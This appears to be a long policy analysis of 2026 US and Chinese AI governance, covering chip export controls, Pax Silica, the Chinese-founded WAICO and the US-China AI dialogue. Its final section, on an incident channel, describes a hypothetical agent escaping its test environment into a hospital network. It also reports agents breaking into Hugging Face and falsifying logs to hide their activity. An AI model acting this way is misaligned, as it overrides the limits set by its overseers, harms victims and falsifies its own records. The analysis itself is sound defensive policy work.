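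The administration's simplest reason for opposing global rules is economic growth. Trump credits AI with extraordinary prosperity around the world, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports, and he thinks regulation would stifle it. He also sees AI as a race that only one country can win. "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins," he said on 20 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). If that is right, any rule that China might secretly break is a bad deal for the United States. Finally, he blames restrictions for helping China. When he launched the Action Plan, he said that the Biden administration's limits on AI exports had alienated partners and driven even friends toward Beijing (Lokmat Times, *US Prez Trump asks tech giants to stop building factories*, 2025).

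The growth argument counts against almost any binding rule, at home or abroad, but the race argument isn't a reason to reject a deal with China that both sides could verify. Trump seems to accept this. In the week of the Shenzhen speech, he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate AI regulations for safety, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The United States is therefore probably firm only on a narrower point than the speech suggests, that no international body should have authority over American AI companies.

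At home the administration relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that he presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. No foreign government is a party, so countries that depend on these companies' models have no formal way to hold the companies to it.

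### Who may buy the chips, and who may rent them

The United States began limiting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. A year later it tightened the limits to stop Nvidia and others from selling chips designed to fall just below the original thresholds. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide. That May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Data centers then multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

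Trump has also loosened the controls on direct sales to China. Officials used to presume that they would refuse a license, but since January 2026 they have judged applications for certain chips case by case. The change was made in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, defends such sales by arguing that the race depends on spreading technology as well as inventing it.

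From December 2025 through May 2026, US officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data cited by Head Topics. These chips may not all have been delivered, and the best-known of them, the H200, is less advanced than Nvidia's best. Still, the number is large compared with China's estimated total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

Chinese companies could not get around the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. Guidance issued in May 2026 confirmed that the license requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But these companies could legally rent the newest chips in someone else's data center.

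On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that gap. Its rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

Exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the chips are going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Officials decide each case separately and consider how well the destination country runs its own export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

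**Remote access.** This part applies to overseas data centers generally, not only those in the five countries. An operator needs a license to give companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed places more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Chinese companies already rent far more than that abroad. Operators must also find out who ultimately owns their customers. Liu Han-Wei, a law professor in Singapore, says in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* that knowing your customer has become a condition of getting the hardware.

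The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies need no license, according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*, because the department does not see the same security threat in them. This could be a large loophole, since Alibaba is an online retailer, ByteDance is a social media company, and both are among China's leading AI developers. Much depends on whether officials can tell a system that recommends videos from one that trains a new model.

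The exemption for American companies matters at least as much to everyone else. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects the rule to affect operators with Chinese customers most, followed by anyone who wants to own chips, such as telecom companies, research institutes and national AI projects. He expects it to affect firms that rent from an American cloud provider much less. A country must therefore ask Washington for chips if it wants its own computing capacity, but mostly doesn't have to if it is willing to depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

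Four days after the rule came out, Trump threatened a ban that would undo much of this. He told reporters he would not let American companies build data centers abroad because "China will take all of them," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He threatened a "tremendous tax" on those that did, The Standard's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) reports. He also admitted that he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers, according to *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* from the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The White House summary did not explain how a ban would work, and only Congress can impose a tax.

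It was only a remark, but if it became policy, the five countries would need American permission to build their own data centers and could no longer count on American companies to build them instead, which would leave China as the obvious supplier.

### Selling the American stack

In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI, and the following spring the Commerce Department invited companies to bid as consortia. A standing consortium has to offer a full technology stack, meaning all the layers an AI service needs: chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or education. The hardware counts as American if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States. Foreign companies can take part unless they are located in China or under Chinese ownership or control, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For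 American AI Exports Program*.

The chosen consortia may get priority in export license reviews and federal credit programs, and American officials can lobby foreign governments for them (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). Priority in license reviews became more valuable in November, when the new chip rule made those reviews matter to buyers in five more countries. That same month the department named 33 consortia, including one with the software company Salesforce (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

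In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the program could become a stamp of approval for deals that industry would pursue anyway. The selection criteria partly address this concern, since officials give more weight to markets where a buyer is choosing between American and Chinese suppliers and Washington could tip the decision. The number of consortia, 33, doesn't measure sales. A contract with a government that had been leaning toward a Chinese supplier would be better evidence that the program changes buyers' decisions.

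### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing Washington has to its own international institution. Its seven founding signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 it had 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The newer members include the EU, India, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, attended the first summit only as a guest.

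Members have signed up to different things, because the group has produced three main texts.

| Text | Signatories | What they agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Reduce "coercive dependencies"; seek to use only networks and data centers free from control by countries of concern; work together on investment security and on enforcing technology controls |
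| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Favor growth over strict regulation of AI; invest in AI infrastructure |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Treat the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure as a shared task; set up working groups |

Pax Silica's obligations are soft. Its founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, lists what the signatories "seek," "support" or "intend," and contains no quotas, votes or penalties. In return, the signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Helberg has called the group an "action platform" and "not another international bureaucracy," according to NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. The sums are modest so far. The United States has committed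 $50 million to PaxPass, a system for clearing trusted cargo more quickly.

The ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November have gone a little further. They now share a broad definition of what they should protect, from chipmaking know-how to ports, and they plan five working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency, WAM. It should be fairly clear by mid-May 2027 whether the groups have produced anything.

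Pax Silica covers more than chips and minerals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts seven mentions of artificial intelligence in its founding declaration and one of semiconductors, and reads the initiative as the front end of the effort to promote the American AI stack. The June statement goes beyond trade by committing its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Thirty-five countries have thereby accepted an international norm about how governments should regulate AI. The United States opposes global rules that would restrain American companies, but it supports an international agreement that asks governments to avoid strict regulation.

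### Does dependence bring other states into line?

The two Southeast Asian countries with the most at stake in the November chip rule responded by cooperating. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his government could help American officials check how companies there use their chips. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so he was offering more than its law required. In Malaysia, which has drawn nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, the trade minister told operators to comply. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports both reactions.

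The growth of Pax Silica is further evidence of this. Even the EU, which regulates AI far more strictly than Washington would like, signed the declaration in June 2026. But it joined the American group partly to depend less on others. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty and mentions a new package of measures to strengthen European chip supply.

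Singapore's experience also shows how little a country can gain from loyalty to the United States. It was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the Commerce Department put it on a list of places with a higher-than-normal risk of diverting chips to China. The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that Singapore's ministries then had to explore with American officials how to get "trusted access" for the country's companies. The founding declaration had more or less promised such access. The suspicion may be justified, since many of the known cases of diversion passed through Southeast Asia, but any government thinking of joining can reasonably question the benefits of membership.

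Other countries are avoiding a choice between the two powers. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO, and the State Department reacted by drafting a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warns that Pax Silica is incompatible with membership in conflicting initiatives. Reuters saw it in August but could not establish when or in what form officials would send it, according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The draft suggests that dependence on American technology is not enough to keep partners out of the Chinese organization.

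Indonesia and Brazil, two of the five countries under the new chip rule, are founding signatories of WAICO. They signed in July, four months before the rule, so it cannot be why they joined, but it does give them a new reason to stay. Richer allies hedge by spending at home. In August 2025, Scott described how the EU, Japan and Australia were funding or planning support for their own AI companies after US trade threats and sudden diplomatic decisions made officials reconsider their reliance on the United States.

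Downloading Chinese open-weight models is the cheapest way for a government to hedge, because it can keep using them whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. But running a large model for millions of people still takes a lot of chips, and the best ones are American. Beijing is also considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models, The Straits Times reports, which could leave other countries with older ones.

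Nvidia lobbied against the limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Nvidia sells the chips, so its warning calls for some caution, but it may be right in the long run. Compliance is visible sooner than any move away from American technology, because a minister can promise cooperation in a day, whereas a national AI program or a switch to Chinese hardware takes years. For now, dependence on American technology seems to secure compliance where American companies have no real competitor and complying is easy, as with letting inspectors count chips in Singapore. It has less effect on which organizations a country joins or which models it uses, because China offers alternatives.

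### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can block Trump's tax on overseas data centers and hold hearings on his chip sales to China. But they cannot make him accept global rules, because a treaty needs a president willing to pursue it and the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

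Congress is more likely to tighten the chip controls, because doing so has support in both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule. In January 2026 the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill against remote access, but it stalled in the Senate.

The bill that worries Beijing most is probably the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which was introduced in April 2026 and would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chip controls limit what Chinese developers can buy today, but equipment controls would also make it harder for China to end its dependence by making its own chips. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit calls such measures "a pretty big red line" in CNA's analysis. Tighter export controls can provoke retaliation. After the United States extended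 export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products need. Both governments then shelved their measures under a truce that currently runs to 10 January 2027.

Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress convenes will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Early reintroduction of the MATCH Act would therefore be a useful sign of the new majority's intentions. Trump could still veto it. He has said that he might allow Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The equipment controls would also need help from the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The Dutch government has joined Pax Silica, but the declaration does not oblige it to stop ASML's sales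 to China.

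## Why has China founded its own AI organization?

China founded WAICO to gain a say it lacked elsewhere over AI rules, and to win support from developing countries by offering them help with the technology. China is outside the OECD and the G7, where rich democracies wrote many of the early AI principles. It has a strong position in the UN, but so does the United States. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and the United States has no vote in it. By early December 2026, WAICO had 38 signatories, at least two of which had approved the treaty. It had no known power to compel any of them to act.

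### From an initiative to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. The day before, the United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China. The initiative is a short list of principles, which China (2025) submitted again to a UN commission on science and technology two years later. In it, China asked governments to give development and security equal weight and to reach agreement through dialogue. China also objected to exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI and to coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. It supported talks on an international institution to govern AI, but within the UN framework.

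In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with US support, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The resolution created no organization, and a year later Beijing proposed one of its own. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Three days earlier, the White House had criticized international bodies in its AI Action Plan.

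Recruiting members took another year. Xi promoted the plan at the APEC summit in South Korea in November 2025, and Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026, the Russian news agency Interfax reports. In June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Yet no country had formally announced that it would join, Stan writes, until 29 signed the treaty on 16 July. The organization they founded is not part of the UN.

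### What the treaty provides

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction," according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's account covers the organization's legal status, aims and seat, but not its governing organs, voting rules or budget, or how many ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. The voting rules and budget would show most clearly how far China can control the organization.

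Russian and other post-Soviet accounts give more detail about its work. Interfax lists three main functions: making technical standards more consistent, helping different AI systems to work together, and encouraging open-source development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, describes the first function as harmonizing standards. That sounds more ambitious, because it could mean writing one standard for everybody, whereas making standards more consistent could mean little more than comparing them. In both accounts members coordinate on standards, and neither mentions a power to impose a standard, inspect a data center or punish a violation.

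Standards can have a large effect even without such powers. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, and a government with few AI engineers may well adopt a foreign standard without changing it. If WAICO's members based their purchasing rules on standards drafted by Chinese companies, Chinese systems would qualify from the start, while American ones might need changes. This is only a possibility for now, because the organization has not started work.

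Ratification has begun slowly. China's legislature approved the treaty, along with several other measures, on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decision, as printed in Beijing Daily, is one sentence long and contains no reservations. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing would push to get the organization running, Yicai reports. Russia's government accepted the treaty on 18 November and told its Foreign Ministry to notify China, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original text and records who has approved it. The role is mostly clerical and gives Beijing little extra influence.

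The treaty has probably not entered into force yet. Клерк.ру gives 26 November as the date, but two approvals would be a very low threshold for a treaty with 38 signatories. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's treaty entered into force six months after signing, and WAICO's would have to do so by mid-January 2027 to match it.

### Who joined, and who stayed out

The Chinese Foreign Ministry named only five of the other founders. The fullest list is in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The website is better known for covering cars, but the list's totals of 10 African and 12 Asian states match those that Stan took from Reuters, and it includes all six post-Soviet states that the RCC named.

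Brazil's membership is also well supported. Stan names Brazil as a member, as do China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on Caixin, and NEWS.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ*, which draws on the Russian agency RIA Novosti. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more states signed at the end of July.

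| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
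| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |

That makes 37. Guo counts 38 founding members, so one more state has signed that is on neither list.

WAICO's signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives to the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing, so many governments were interested enough to attend but did not sign. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU state stayed out. So did Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Singapore.

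China has had the most success recruiting members among its neighbors. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have signed, and so have four of the five Central Asian states. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, three of the five countries under the November chip rule, belong to WAICO. The UAE and Singapore, which have built much of their AI policy on American chips, joined Pax Silica instead. States with more American technology to lose may therefore be warier of Beijing's organization, although Malaysia, which has a huge data center industry, is an exception.

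Most signatories use AI built by others, and only China makes leading models. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models, and he hopes membership will help sell Russian products abroad. The membership is sensible for sharing access to AI but would be poor for limiting advanced AI, because the United States is not included.

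### What China offers

The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The places are spread over five years, according to China Economic Review. That is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN. Xi also promised to set up AI application centers jointly with six regional and other groupings, including ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League. He said that China would help 30 countries use Mazu, its AI system for early warnings of dangerous weather.

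These offers are useful, and the weather system could save lives. But Xi made the offers to developing countries and regional groupings in general, and many of those countries have not signed the treaty, so a government doesn't seem to need WAICO membership to benefit. It may join anyway to please Beijing, or to help shape the organization's rules before they are settled.

Xi's reported offers include no computing power, which most of these countries lack. At the same conference, the Chinese company Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many chips so that large data centers can train large models. Chinese companies have built much of Africa's mobile network, so they already have customers and engineers there, which could help them sell such systems. But Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, so each system sent abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese developers.

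If the supply improves, the training courses could matter more than their number suggests, because engineers who learn to build on one company's chips and software are often reluctant to switch. Nvidia reported that it was effectively shut out of China's data center market by the end of its 2026 financial year, InfoCom notes, and that this had helped rivals build larger communities of customers and developers. China would benefit in the same way if foreign engineers trained on its systems.

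Open-weight models cost China almost nothing to share. Anyone can download one and adapt it to a local language, which few leading American models allow. According to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in the week of the signing. Moonshot is a private company and the timing may be a coincidence, but it suited Beijing's argument. Because WAICO is tasked with encouraging open-source development, Chinese diplomats can present the release of open models, a commercial strategy, as a public service.

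A model of that size is still hard to run. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a country would need 35 of them to load one copy, and many more to serve a large population. Smaller open models run on a single machine, but governments that want the best open models will usually have to rent computing power from an American or Chinese company.

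Beijing is reportedly interested in restricting foreign access to its leading models, which would weaken the offer further. China cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so users would keep their access, but a model that proved dangerous could not be withdrawn. In the same speech as the training offer, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of every copy, and anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards. WAICO's reported functions do not include deciding which models are too dangerous to publish.

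### A service, a rival or an empty shell?

Beijing presents WAICO as a service to poorer countries. Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that WAICO should prevent an "intelligence divide" between countries. António Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference that every nation needs a seat at the table.

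Most of the signatories are developing countries with no seat in the OECD or the G7, which supports this account fairly well. The offers are weaker evidence, since they are small and could go ahead without a new organization. Guterres has backed WAICO, and Xinhua quotes him calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, but this polite phrase does not give it a role in the UN's own work. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may see WAICO differently.

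Others see WAICO as a rival forum that China can steer. China Economic Review describes it as a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. WAICO is legally outside that system, but this doesn't prove that it is a rival. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also an independent organization, and it works with the UN under a formal agreement. If WAICO signed a similar agreement, that would be good evidence that it is meant to supplement the UN.

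China has the means to steer WAICO. It initiated and hosts the organization, is the only member with leading models, and will probably pay much of the budget. A government that wants training places or cheap equipment is unlikely to oppose the country providing them. Wang also told his Pakistani counterpart that China had created WAICO together with "like-minded" countries, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is for everyone.

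But the members have their own interests. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, yet its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for AI. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam try to stay on good terms with both powers. According to the news site Rambler, the Russian Foreign Ministry has said it will help improve how WAICO works so that it reflects all members' interests. That suggests the working rules aren't settled and that Russia doesn't want China to write them alone. If each member has one vote, smaller states could outvote China, whereas votes weighted by contributions would favor it. China can probably set the agenda under either rule, but it will have much less control over what members do in other organizations.

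On the evidence so far, WAICO is a thin organization that has yet to start work. Its reported functions are modest, and Xi's most concrete promises don't depend on it. WAICO could still become more influential without new legal powers, because governments that align their AI strategies in Shanghai may also vote together elsewhere. If every UN member voted in the General Assembly, 38 votes would be well over a third of the 97 needed for a simple majority. They would also be useful in the bodies where engineers and governments agree on technical standards. A published budget, a permanent staff and a first set of standards would be signs that WAICO is becoming a working organization.

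### Why Beijing also wants a central role for the UN

China still supports a role for the UN in AI governance. On 28 September 2026 Guo said that Beijing wants this role to be central, and he also called China's new dialogue with the United States an important pathway, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Russian Foreign Ministry also expects WAICO to treat the UN as the central place for global discussion of AI and to support negotiations there.

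These positions are quite compatible. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, and China can veto any binding decision of the Security Council. UN talks are also slow and depend heavily on consensus, so China runs little risk that they will soon lead to inspections of its data centers. Supporting the UN commits Beijing to little and makes Washington, which rejects central control by international bodies, look isolated. WAICO lets China start projects without waiting for American consent. In Morse and Keohane's terms, China has an outside option while it keeps its influence in the older institution.

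This policy does not include slowing AI development. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China would balance development and security through laws, application standards and ethical guidelines, China Economic Review reports. Such rules govern how people build and use AI without limiting how fast it advances. A freeze would lock in the American lead. The developing countries in WAICO have little reason to want one either, because they joined to get more AI. Beijing might accept narrower limits, such as keeping AI away from terrorists, because those would not stop it from catching up.

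## What can Washington and Beijing agree between themselves?

So far the two governments have agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has published a signed text, and nothing they have announced limits what a company may build. A deal that set limits would need a way to detect cheating, and the two sides have not begun to discuss in public how to do that.

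### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and after each meeting their governments described the results differently.

The first summit was in Beijing in May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His short statement didn't mention a protocol or non-state actors.

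The first round of that dialogue took place in the United States just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the dialogue had been part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

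The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. Both said that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI and that they would set up a channel for incidents. Their timing differed slightly, with ChinaTechNews quoting the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as promising it "in November 2026."

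They differed more over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence," while China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi added a promise to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

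In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

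Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa gives an account close to China's in *Доналд Тръмп: Не подкрепям „независимостта на Тайван“*. It reports that Xi said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to the Chinese readout cited by CNA. The White House had not yet published its own readout.

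Trump says he and Xi both want moderate regulation, and he told Fox News that it must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but that no written statement from the talks includes this claim.

The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unconfirmed whether they met that day and, if so, what they achieved.

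| Status in early December 2026 | Commitments on AI |
|---|---|
| Signed | None that either government has published |
| Announced by both | A regular dialogue; a channel for incidents |
| Announced by the US only | A protocol on non-state actors (May); an exchange of testing practices; "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation; human involvement in major military decisions |
| Announced by China only | Joint prevention of misuse and abuse |
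| Operating | The dialogue, with one confirmed round |
| Not known to be operating | The incident channel |

The American column lists more promises, mostly because Trump and Bessent give more interviews. Beijing may have agreed to more than it has announced, but it can easily disown promises that only Washington has made public.

The AI dialogue is also attached to the trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September round, United Daily News reports. It helps that they meet often and report to the presidents, but they also bargain over tariffs, so a collapse of the trade truce could end the AI talks too. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that leaving disputes over chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24.

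Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing sees infighting in Washington and doesn't really know whom it can talk to.

### How would an incident channel work?

Besides setting up a phone line, which is the easy part, each government has to learn about incidents at home, decide which ones to tell the other about, and employ people who can explain them. VOA asked several American specialists how this could work.

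Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state agency, far too long for an international alert. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but they may not cover an AI agent that harms someone else's network.

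The governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and the specialists differ on what it would be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

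Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning than Chan's, under which a message might arrive only after the damage. But it would also produce many more messages, some about trivial break-ins. A two-level system would probably work better than either trigger alone. Engineers would exchange routine notices, and senior officials would hear only about serious harm or an intrusion that nobody has managed to stop.

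Suppose an American company is testing an agent over a weekend. The agent escapes its test environment, finds a badly protected server, and enters a Chinese hospital's network.

1. **Somebody notices.** It may well be the hospital. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents had probably done it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that OpenAI published in August. The channel therefore has to carry questions from the victim's government as well as warnings from the developer's.
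2. **The company stops the agent and reports it.** It cuts the agent's access, saves the evidence, and tells a designated federal office. It can't rely on what the agent recorded about itself, because the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA notes. Records from network equipment that the agent could not reach are safer.
3. **Technical staff check the threshold.** They establish whether the system is abroad, what it does, and whether the intrusion is continuing. An intrusion at a hospital would pass under Triolo's test at once, but under Chan's only if it caused serious harm.
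4. **Officials decide what to reveal.** A full report would describe how the agent got in and so teach the other side a method of attack. It might also reveal how capable an unreleased model is.
5. **The message goes out.** It could give the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses that the traffic came from and the system affected, state that no government ordered it, and name an engineer to call. It does not need to include the model's weights, its instructions, or the security flaw it used elsewhere.
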